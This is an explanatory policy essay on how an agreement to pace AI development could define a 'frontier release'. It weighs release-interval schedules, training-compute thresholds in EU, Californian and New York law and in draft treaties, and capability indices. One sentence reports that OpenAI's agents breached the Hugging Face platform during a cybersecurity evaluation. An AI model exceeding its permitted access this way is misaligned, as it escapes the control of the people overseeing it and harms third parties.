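# Defining a "frontier release" in an agreement to slow AI development

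## What a slowdown agreement needs the definition to do

A slowdown agreement is a commitment among AI developers, or among states, to lengthen the time between advances in AI without stopping development. In one version, each developer promises to wait a minimum time between major new models. This requires a rule for telling major new models from the other changes developers constantly release, such as bug fixes, adjustments to a chatbot's tone, added search tools, and smaller, cheaper versions of existing models. Occasionally, developers release a model that can do things no earlier model could. A release that starts a new waiting period is a frontier release ("frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable current models), and a change that does not is a minor update.

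The way developers build models makes the boundary hard to draw. Training begins with pretraining, usually the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous stock of examples. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but follows instructions poorly. In post-training, developers change what the base model can do and how it behaves by fine-tuning it on chosen examples and applying reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. A developer can post-train the same base model repeatedly and sell each result under a new name or the old one. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in all this training, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, roughly a single addition or multiplication.

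### Slowing down and stopping

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, called for developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A pause of this kind temporarily halts work above a threshold, whereas a slowdown lets the work continue at a rate the parties control. People in the industry now mostly call this "pacing", which *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes as developing AI faster when security and resilience look adequate and slower when they do not. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Some proposals would still slow progress a great deal. The LessWrong post *An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, for example, calls for progress on the scale of 2025's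 to take five to ten years.

Not everyone agrees that a slowdown is better than a pause. One reader replied to that post that the two are much the same in practice, except that a pause is simpler and so easier for governments to enforce. The reader conceded that few people had tried to work out a slowdown in detail, and that it might turn out to be the easier of the two. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief, Dario Amodei, called stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable. Lifland replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the US should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) also treats a pause as a stopgap until measures that let training resume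 are ready.

A ban on training above a threshold is simpler to define than a minimum interval between releases. The ban requires only a judgement about whether each training run is above the threshold. A minimum interval requires a threshold and also a running count of releases, because every counted release starts a new wait. If the waits grow longer as the count rises, an early mistake in the count affects every later release date.

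The definition became a practical matter in the second half of 2026. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The software developer Simon Willison soon reported 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was by then saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported his remark after OpenAI's agents had breached the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Amodei's first essay followed on 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Altman,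 Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed its direction within nine hours, but added that it remained to be seen whether they agreed on what "slow" means. In mid-November Leicht wrote that no one yet knew what pacing meant or how to put it into practice.

### A schedule of lengthening intervals

*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, by LessWrong contributor NelsonDP, was online by June 2026, before the July statement. It sets out a fairly concrete plan in which each developer would accept a minimum interval between its own frontier releases. The interval would start at about two weeks and grow by about two more after each frontier release, up to a negotiated ceiling such as 12 or 24 weeks. Developers would spend the time on deeper safety work. Outside testers would try to make the model misbehave, reviewers would examine it, and the developer would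 publish a summary of its risks.

NelsonDP borrows phased, reciprocal limits from nuclear arms control. All parties slow together by a small amount at each step, so none gives up much of its relative position at once. If an outsider races ahead, the parties can shorten the intervals between releases again. The plan is also meant to appeal to Chinese developers, who NelsonDP estimates are three to six months behind the American frontier and would lose little from a few weeks' delay.

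With a 12-week ceiling, the intervals are 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 weeks. They sum to 42 weeks, so a developer that always released on the first permitted day would reach the ceiling in under ten months. With a 24-week ceiling, the twelve intervals sum to 156 weeks, or three years.

These sums are incomplete because developers already release new models less often than every two weeks. NelsonDP assumes a release every four to six weeks, so a minimum interval of two or even four weeks would change nothing. But NelsonDP also describes the first step as an agreement by everyone "to delay their next model release by 2 weeks", and a delay added to the usual interval would take effect at once. The wording allows either a minimum interval or an added delay. For a developer that would otherwise release every five weeks, the two readings have the following effects.

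| Frontier release after signing | Figure in the schedule (weeks) | Actual wait if the figure is a minimum interval | Actual wait if the figure is an added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Second | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Third | 6 | 6 | 11 |
| Fourth | 8 | 8 | 13 |
| Fifth | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Sixth | 12 | 12 | 17 |
| Total | 42 | 46 | 72 |

Without any agreement, the six releases would take 30 weeks, so the minimum interval adds 16 weeks to the whole run and the added delay adds 42. Over the first three releases, they add one week and twelve weeks respectively. NelsonDP describes a delay of one or two weeks per quarter as a marginal burden for a Chinese developer, which fits the early steps of a minimum interval much better than it fits an added delay. A minimum interval is also easier to check. To apply an added delay, someone has to establish when the developer would otherwise have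 released the model, which no outsider knows and the developer may not know either.

Under either reading, the schedule limits how often a developer releases but not how much capability each release adds. Segreto argues in *The Release Clock* that release frequency by itself is close to noise, and that the informative signal combines the gap between releases with the size of each jump in capability. A developer that ships every twelve weeks can put twelve weeks of progress into each model. The agreement still provides time between jumps for testing and adjustment, but only if it counts the releases that contain them.

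### Three tests in one sentence

NelsonDP suggests, almost in passing, that a frontier release might be the "first public deployment of a model that exceeds agreed capability or compute thresholds", excluding patches and minor product updates. A release must meet all three tests in this definition to start a new waiting period.

The threshold test determines which models the rule covers. A compute threshold covers models trained with more than a set amount of compute, measured in FLOP, and a capability threshold covers models above a set level of measured ability. Either one exempts small developers whose models are nowhere near the frontier. NelsonDP joins the two with "or", which leaves open which threshold to use and what happens when a model exceeds only one.

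The deployment test dates a release from its public deployment, when the developer makes the model available to people outside its own organization. This normally happens openly, with an announcement. The test does not count a developer's use of its own model before release, however long it lasts. It is also not obvious which date counts when a developer gives a model to a few dozen chosen customers first and to everyone else two months later.

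The exclusion for minor updates lets a developer maintain a released model, for example by correcting a fault, without having to wait again. NelsonDP gives no criterion for what counts as "minor".

NelsonDP counts ease of verification among the plan's attractions, since anyone can see when a model is released even if its technical details stay secret. The dates are easy to verify, but someone must still decide which releases count, and NelsonDP concedes that this would probably require compute and capability thresholds. An outside observer who knows only the release dates can apply the deployment test but not the other two, which require knowing how the developer trained the model and what changed since the last one.

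### What a mistake costs

Suppose a developer has just made its fourth counted release and must wait ten weeks before the next. In week three it finds a flaw that lets users extract dangerous instructions, and it retrains the model to fix it. If the repaired model counts as a frontier release, the developer has to hold it until week ten, leaving users with a known flaw for seven weeks. The next interval is then twelve weeks, so the new model it had planned for week ten slips to week 22. To avoid such delays, a developer would be tempted to leave small faults alone or save repairs for the next big launch, and the agreement would make released models less safe.

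*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a later proposal on LessWrong, addresses a similar case. It concerns waits before a developer uses a model internally, but the difficulty is the same. An auditor could release one named version of a model early, solely to respond to a specific incident, such as a harmful model already doing damage that a patched one could counter. A standards body or legislature would then confirm or revoke the decision. Because the exception covers only emergencies, it would not help with routine fixes, which are far more numerous.

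The opposite mistake is to let a new model through as an update. The developer skips the wait, and the next interval does not lengthen because the release isn't counted. At the twelve-week ceiling, releasing one such model midway between each pair of counted releases would bring back a pace of one new model every six weeks, which is within the range NelsonDP assumes for developers under no agreement. Competitors that kept to the schedule would fall behind. Since the plan allows the parties to shorten their intervals when someone defects, one disputed update could undo the slowdown for everybody, whether the developer cheated or honestly disagreed about what counts as minor.

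A developer will complain at once if the rule wrongly counts its patch as a frontier release, but if a new model wrongly passes as a patch, the developer gains and outsiders may have no way to tell. Developers that classify their own releases will therefore tend to err toward calling them patches, which is presumably why annawang adds a penalty for a developer that declares a model outside the rule and later finds that it was inside.

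Both mistakes also do more harm as the schedule advances. In the first months, when the minimum intervals are two and four weeks, a misclassified patch causes little or no delay for a developer that releases every five weeks, and almost any definition would do. Once the interval reaches its ceiling of 24 weeks, the same misclassification can push the next model back by nearly half a year. A lack of disputes early on would therefore be weak evidence that the definition is sound.

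### Why a fixed threshold stops sorting

If the parties set the threshold just above the best model that exists when they sign, the first model to exceed it is plainly a frontier release. The same developer's later flagships will exceed it too. But so will a repaired version of any of these models, because fixing a fault doesn't reduce a model's training compute and leaves its abilities about the same.

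The process takes a little longer for developers further back. By NelsonDP's figures, a Chinese company three to six months behind and releasing monthly would put out about three to six models before one counted. NelsonDP might welcome this as room to catch up, while an American competitor might well object. Within about half a year, the threshold would no longer distinguish one flagship from another at any leading developer. It would still be useful for excluding small models and small companies, but a fixed capability threshold would become less useful for that too once cheap models reached the level that only the best had reached before.

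The deployment test doesn't solve this problem either. A patched model is, strictly, a new set of weights (the numbers adjusted in training that make up the model), and the public has never had access to those exact weights. Whether its launch is the "first public deployment of a model" depends on whether it is a different model, which the exclusion for minor updates has to settle. Because the threshold is exceeded every time and the deployment test doesn't settle whether the model is different, the whole agreement depends on the word "minor", which NelsonDP leaves undefined.

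The parties could raise the threshold at set dates, but they would have to guess the pace of progress in advance. A threshold set too low would again fail to separate frontier releases from the rest, and one set too high would miss real advances. annawang's rule ties the threshold to the models themselves. It keeps an absolute floor to exclude harmless models, and above that floor it covers a model family once any version is "substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait". Applied to public releases, this would leave out most patches without a separate exclusion, since a repaired model is seldom much more capable than the original. It would also stop a developer from avoiding the rule through a series of small improvements, because each model is compared with the last one that waited, not the last one released, so small gains add up until they cross the margin. The parties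 would have to agree on a scale for capability and define "substantially" as a number on it.

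## Defining a frontier release by training compute

The parties can set a compute threshold by agreeing only on a number, on a scale that every developer already uses, without first agreeing on a test of ability.

Developers also know a model's training compute early, because they budget for a training run before it starts. A company can therefore tell months ahead that a model will start a new waiting period, and can plan the launch around it. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the request of the state's governor, call the moment when a quantity becomes measurable its "determination time". Test results have a later determination time because the model must exist first, and evidence of a model's impact comes later still. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, agrees that regulating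 by capability would be more direct, but notes that people often discover what a system can do only after training or even after release. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would also have preferred a limit on capabilities, but chose compute because "no one has the technical ability to confidently predict" before training what a new AI will be able to do.

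That argument is stronger for a rule about training than for a rule about releases, because by the release date the developer has a finished model and can test it. A slowdown agreement therefore needs early knowledge mainly for planning.

Another advantage of using compute is that large training runs need thousands of expensive chips, a great deal of electricity and buildings that are hard to hide. Belfield estimates that regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies, and notes that many steps in making the chips have only one to three suppliers, fewer than any of the goods under nuclear export controls. An inspector who knows how many chips a developer ran, and for how long, can calculate the most compute the developer could have used without seeing the model.

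### How to estimate it

A language model reads its training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. To predict the next token, it uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, and gives the usual estimate:

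training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 200 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, training compute is 6 × 200 billion × 15 trillion = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The calculation counts only active parameters because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the idle ones add almost nothing to the total. This model is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 (a one followed by 25 zeros) and well below the 10^26 in California's law. To reach California's threshold at the same size, its developer would need about 83 trillion tokens.

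The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the EU's AI Act give this formula and a second one based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at 989 trillion operations a second in the usual 16-bit format. At 40% of peak, 10,000 of them would train the example model in about 53 days. Someone can use the second formula to check a developer's accounts against its data centre.

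The Commission accepts any method that is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. For the example model, that margin runs from about 1.3 to 2.3 × 10^25, all above the EU threshold of 10^25. But a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 could have used slightly more than 10^25 and still be within the margin. The parties to a slowdown agreement would have to say whether such a model counts, since a wait of up to 24 weeks could depend on it.

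Outsiders have a much harder time determining training compute. The research group Epoch AI tracks the largest models, and where developers disclose too little, it infers compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which wrongly put the model above the EU threshold. Training compute is an objective measure, but outsiders can't know the exact figure unless the developer shares its records or lets someone monitor its chips.

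### The lines in laws and draft treaties

Existing laws use compute to decide who must test, report and disclose. Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models and poses "systemic risk", so its provider must evaluate it, report serious incidents and keep it secure. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), regulators gained the power in August 2026 to fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and in serious cases to request that they withdraw a model from the market.

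California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. The governor signed it in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amended version closely tracks California's law in many respects. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

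Scher and colleagues set their thresholds far lower. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. A separate limit of 10^23 applies to post-training, mainly to stop people from greatly improving models already in circulation when the treaty began. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports other treaty proposals with thresholds at 10^23, 10^24 and 2.5 × 10^25. Much of the difference comes from what each agreement is for. Scher and colleagues wanted a threshold below the level at which they expect danger, and knowingly put it under the 3 × 10^24 that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used for its V3 model. A slowdown agreement is meant to let new models through at a measured pace, so its threshold would have to be much closer to the compute used for the best current models.

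| Rule | Line (FLOP) | Does post-training count? | Does making synthetic data count? | Do reused models count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | 10^25 | Yes | Yes, unless the data are public | Merged or inherited weights do; the training of a distillation "teacher" does not |
| California SB 53 (in force) | 10^26 | Yes | Not named | The original run counts along with later changes |
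| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 | Amended law closely tracks California's | Amended law closely tracks California's | The December 2025 text added costly distillation |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (proposal) | 10^24 ban; 10^23 for post-training; 10^22 for monitoring | Yes, with its own limit | Not named; the definition covers processes that adjust parameters | Further training of a pre-treaty model is post-training |

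In the table, "synthetic data" means training text that another model has written. Distillation is a related technique in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher".

The Commission has the most detailed rules for counting training compute. In general, a developer must count all compute that adds to a model's abilities. If it generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It may leave out evaluations, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models that score answers during reinforcement learning. It may also leave out the training of a distillation teacher, even though the student's abilities may come mainly from the teacher.

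Scher and colleagues' draft is less clear about whether compute from separate training runs is added together. The ban applies to "any training run" above the limit, while the notes refer to the total operations used to train an AI. Under the first wording, a developer could improve one model through several runs that each stay below the limit but together exceed it. A slowdown agreement that used compute would need to state clearly that the limit applies to the total across runs.

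### How many models a fixed line catches

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives a median forecast of 165 released models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval 103 to 306), and 81 trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (90% interval 45 to 148).

They began with the world's total computation for AI, which they assumed would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of an outside forecast of 3.4 and a historical rate of 6.3. They assumed 40% of that compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. To divide the training compute among models of different sizes, they used a pattern in Epoch AI's data on notable models from 2017 to 2023, in which models ten times larger have, as a group, received roughly ten times as much compute. They let the largest run of each year use roughly 5% to 50% of the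 training total, filled each size band with models until that band's compute was used up, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times.

When Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, their intervals contained every actual count. This is a fairly weak test, because they had fitted the model to data from the same years. They also warn that their medians are probably too low, because the database leaves out models that weren't considered notable.

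Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP had 33 entries by mid-2025. That was roughly on course for Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 45 by the end of the year, up from an actual 24 at the end of 2024. Epoch AI had estimates above 10^26 FLOP for only two models, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, compared with a median forecast of seven for the end of the year. But the list gives no compute figure for several of the most likely candidates, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the true count may be higher. For the end of 2026, the median forecasts are 77 models above 10^25 and 24 above 10^26. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) cites Epoch AI projections of 357 models above 10^25 and 239 above 10^26 by 2030.

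A slowdown agreement counts releases, and the number of releases above each line must be higher than these counts of models, because Epoch AI enters a model once, however many fine-tuned versions its developer later sells. The forecast also suggests that a fixed line, besides failing to separate one flagship from the next, gradually brings developers that are nowhere near the frontier into the agreement.

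### What loosens the link to ability

Compute is worth counting only because it tends to track what a model can do. Epoch AI, in its model-count project, calls it "a useful proxy" because it is related to benchmark scores. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals assume more compute and data will keep improving performance, and that they would be much less compelling if algorithms improved a great deal.

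The average error of 2.2 in Epoch AI's inferred figures indicates how loosely scores track compute. An error of that size matters a lot when distinguishing one flagship from its successor, but hardly matters when distinguishing a model at 10^24 from one at 10^26.

Compute is a loose measure of ability partly because better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less compute every year. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three a year. A model that took 10^26 FLOP to train could then be matched with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP after two years and 3.7 × 10^24 after three, which is below the EU threshold. DeepSeek's R1, which Bommasani and colleagues named among the noteworthy frontier models of March 2025, is already below that threshold, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by Scher and colleagues' estimate.

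Distillation transfers ability from a teacher model to a student model, so the student's compute total may not include the compute used to train the teacher. This matters more for a slowdown agreement than for existing laws. A developer could train a very large model, keep it for its own use and release only the student. Under the EU's counting rules, the student could fall below the compute threshold even if it had most of the teacher's ability.

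Training compute is harder to calculate for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. In pretraining, the model learns from every token it reads, and the factor of six is based on that. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a problem, and a grader scores them. Writing takes only about two operations per parameter per token, but the model may write a vast number of attempts, and the developer may discard most of them. A rule that counts only the compute used to adjust parameters would miss much of this work. Epoch AI doesn't infer compute from benchmark scores for models such as OpenAI's o1, which reason at length before they answer, because the usual relation between compute and scores may not hold for them.

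After training, a developer can further raise a model's performance by letting it think for longer, try a problem several times or work with tools and a memory. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's threshold, the revoked US executive order on AI and Britain's emerging code of practice, and finds that none of them covers computation at the time of use. Ansari argues that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier. This is a problem for a slowdown agreement because a developer could give an existing model ten times as long to think, and so offer customers a noticeably more capable product, without changing its training compute.

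Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, sort the ways a capable model can stay under a compute threshold into four groups: heavy fine-tuning of a smaller model, reuse of what an existing model has learned, enlarging a trained model instead of starting afresh, and using more computation when the model is run. Developers already do most of these things to save money, so a strong model just under the threshold is poor evidence of cheating, and a penalty for deliberate evasion would be hard to apply. The rule for counting compute therefore has to account for these methods.

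### Counting everything

The most direct reply is to count compute cumulatively. The EU and California both add post-training to the original run, and the Commission also adds the compute behind private synthetic data and merged weights. Pistillo and Villalobos would also adjust a model's total for the compute its developer saved by reusing or expanding an older model, or by relying on computation when the model is used. But they acknowledge that current estimates of those savings come from experiments not designed to measure them. If a developer disputed its adjustment, the parties would be arguing about the model's ability again, which they had hoped to avoid by choosing compute.

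New York's original text had a simpler rule for distillation. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), a model distilled from a frontier model was itself a frontier model if the distillation compute cost more than $5 million. A similar clause in a slowdown agreement would cover a model distilled from a very large unreleased one. It would also cover some of the smaller, cheaper versions of released models that developers release for ordinary commercial reasons, and each of those would start a new waiting period.

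Under cumulative counting, a repaired model stays over any threshold that the original model crossed. If the developer of the example model spends 10^22 FLOP on fixing a fault, the total rises from 1.8 × 10^25 to 1.801 × 10^25. This is mostly harmless in a disclosure law, because the developer already has the paperwork, but an agreement that sets minimum intervals between releases would also need to exempt minor updates, with a limit on how much compute they may add. The EU has a similar rule, based on a third of the original compute, for deciding when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties.

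### Moving the line

A threshold can also rise as the largest training runs grow. Kumar and Manning tested a threshold of one-tenth of the largest training run so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend, although the 90% intervals run from 6 to 35. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* similarly defines a frontier model as one that was in the top ten by training compute when it was released.

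Their forecasts for fixed thresholds suggest a simpler schedule: raising the threshold tenfold every two years would keep the number of models above it about constant. The median count is 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, 24 above 10^26 at the end of 2026 and 27 above 10^27 at the end of 2028. The parties could write this schedule into the agreement at the start, though they would be relying on the forecast.

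One weakness of a threshold tied to the largest training run is that a single developer can raise it for everyone. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was trained with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. A threshold at one-tenth of that would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Later that month, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its flagship at the time, for which Epoch AI's central estimate is 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Grok-3 would therefore probably have kept Claude 3.7 Sonnet from counting as a frontier release.

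People also disagree about whether the threshold should rise or fall over time. It should rise as training runs grow if it is meant to pick out the largest models, but fall as algorithms improve if it is meant to catch models above a certain level of ability. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure partly as a buffer against such improvements. A slowdown agreement has both aims, but a single number can't serve both. One attempt to solve this was in an early draft of SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The draft covered any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024. This accounts for better algorithms, but only by turning the compute threshold into a capability threshold.

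### Compute as a first filter

Many defenders of compute thresholds now propose a more limited role for them. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting from a rule's purpose. They distinguish thresholds based on the developer (such as its headcount), the cost of the model, the model's measured properties, and its impact (such as its number of users). They advise against headcount and similar measures because small companies such as DeepSeek can build very influential models. Of the cost measures, they think compute may still be the most attractive, since it can be measured early and by fairly authoritative methods. But they conclude that it should not be used alone, because it gives little indication of how people will use a model, varies widely between text, image and video models, and goes out of date quickly. In their view, it works best as an easy first screen to identify developers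 that merit closer scrutiny.

The EU's threshold already works somewhat like this. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Sexton notes that California and New York have no explicit power to do this. The California Legislature found in *California SB 53* (2025) that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that further legislation may then be needed.

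In a slowdown agreement, a model above the filter would go to a second test, which would decide whether its release starts a new waiting period. The workload looks manageable, since Kumar and Manning's medians imply about 32 new models above 10^25 FLOP across all developers during 2026, plus any updated versions they release. A low filter is safer than a high one because an unremarkable model above it only requires an extra review, whereas a strong model below it never reaches the second test unless the parties can designate it individually, as the Commission can.

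This arrangement removes some of the certainty that made compute appealing. A developer planning a training run would know months ahead that its model might count as a frontier release, but would not know whether it did until the second test.

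## Defining a frontier release by measured capability

A slowdown agreement is meant to limit how fast AI capabilities grow, so its parties could test each model and count it as a frontier release if it is markedly more capable than earlier models. Tests detect capability gains from any source, including gains from distillation and longer thinking time that a compute threshold can miss.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that capability thresholds have become the most common type of threshold in the frameworks companies use to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It regards capability as a compromise because it is more directly linked to danger than compute is and easier to measure than risk itself.

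Outsiders can also check a capability score more easily than a compute total. Anyone who can buy access to a released model can test it without seeing the developer's records or chips.

A capability rule also responds when progress speeds up. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI systems, studied how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company's capabilities now advance about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If the parties count every gain of a given size, Anthropic would reach the next one in about half the time. A compute threshold would not detect this speedup if it came from better methods.

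### How a capability index works

No single test would stay useful long enough to define a frontier release. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* notes that benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that developers use to compare models, tend to saturate within one to three years. The best models then score near the maximum, and the benchmark can't distinguish between them. A capability index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses 41, according to Epoch AI.

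The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how fast the score changes on either side of that point. Epoch AI uses only benchmark results and finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit all the results together. Two models can be compared without being tested on all the same benchmarks. If one was tested on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and the other on the medium one and a hard one, the medium benchmark connects them.

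Epoch AI then rescales the scores so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet sits at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. How much each point raises a model's expected score on a benchmark depends partly on the benchmark's slope. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but WeirdML has a shallow slope and ARC-AGI a steeper one. When a model improves from 145 to 150, its expected score rises from 49% to 59% on WeirdML and from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

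The two anchor models came out about 14 months apart, so a five-point gain took a little over three months on average. Progress may now be faster. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) reads a trend of 29 points a year, or five points every nine weeks, from METR's chart of Anthropic's in-house version of the index. However, that version relies mostly on internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to a page of third-party notes titled *Epoch AI*.

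Some of Epoch AI's rules would need to change before the index could be used in an agreement. Epoch AI refits the scale as new results arrive, so a model's score can change after its release, and the parties would have to freeze the score used for a ruling. Epoch AI also leaves out any model with fewer than four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, so a model that scored above 90% on nearly every test would have no index score. A sensible agreement would automatically count such a model as a frontier release.

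### Four places to draw the line

The simplest design is to set a fixed score and count any release above it, say 165, as a frontier release. This rule is easy to state and check, but like any fixed threshold, it soon stops distinguishing flagship models from releases that only fix existing ones.

The parties could instead count a release as frontier when the model first reaches a dangerous level of ability in one domain, such as biology or cyberattack. The wait would then come when outside testers and safety staff have the most work to do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found its members close to agreement on the core question in biology, which is whether a model significantly helps people with little scientific training to obtain, make or deploy a biological threat, compared with other resources. They agreed less on which resources to compare against.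 As of May 2025, Anthropic used the online resources of 2023, OpenAI the tools of 2021, and Amazon whatever was publicly available at the time. A moving baseline can hide a steady rise in danger, because each new model adds only a little to what people already have. The companies also had not defined "significant", so each relied on its own judgement.

Dangerous capability levels are also too few to pace releases. OpenAI's framework had two for biology, "High" and "Critical", and a developer can reach each for the first time only once, so that part of the rule would no longer apply after two counted releases. A test based on dangerous levels makes more sense as an addition to another design, so that a release that first reaches a dangerous level counts even if the model's general gain is small.

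A step rule counts a release as frontier when the model scores a set amount above the same developer's last frontier release. It replaces "substantially more capable" in annawang's rule with a number and, like that rule, guards against developers using a series of small updates to avoid the definition.

A fair step should represent the same improvement whatever a developer's starting level. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no available measure of AI has this property. Temperature in Celsius has it, because one degree is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale. Benchmark scores can usually rank two models but can't show how much better one is.

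METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, provides some evidence for this. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated it for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Under a rule based on multiples of the time horizon, a developer on the easy stretch would have to wait more often for less real progress. The objection doesn't rule out a step rule, because the parties need a convention they can all accept more than they need a true unit of ability. They would have to revisit the size of the step, though, and developers on an easy stretch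 could fairly complain.

The remaining design compares a model with the best ones already available. The Frontier Model Forum defines a frontier model as one that is better than all models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to any general-purpose AI that performs "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art".

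These tests are nearly the same, since both set the bar at about the best of a year ago. But a powerful model that a developer shares with only a few dozen partners does not raise the Forum's bar, because it isn't widely deployed. Brundage and colleagues could well count that model as the "state of the art", which would make their bar higher and cover fewer models. The tests would also give different results if progress stopped for a year. A new model that only equalled the best would then pass Brundage and colleagues' test but fail the Forum's, because it would have to beat models that were by then a year old.

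A year is a wide margin for a slowdown agreement. Brundage and colleagues were deciding which developers should be audited, and including nearly everyone close to the frontier does no harm there. The parties to a slowdown agreement would probably want a tighter threshold for starting a waiting period, such as "better than every model now deployed".

To compare the designs, suppose the leading developer's last frontier release scores 170, a follower's scores 160, and the best model that has been widely available for a year scores 150. The table leaves out dangerous levels, which depend on separate tests.

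| New release | Score | Fixed score of 165 | Five points above own last frontier release | Better than all models out for a year | Better than every model deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's repaired model | 170.5 | Counts | Does not count | Counts | Counts, by half a point |
| Leader's next flagship | 177 | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Follower's next flagship | 169 | Counts | Counts | Counts | Does not count |
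| Follower's cheap model | 152 | Does not count | Does not count | Counts | Does not count |

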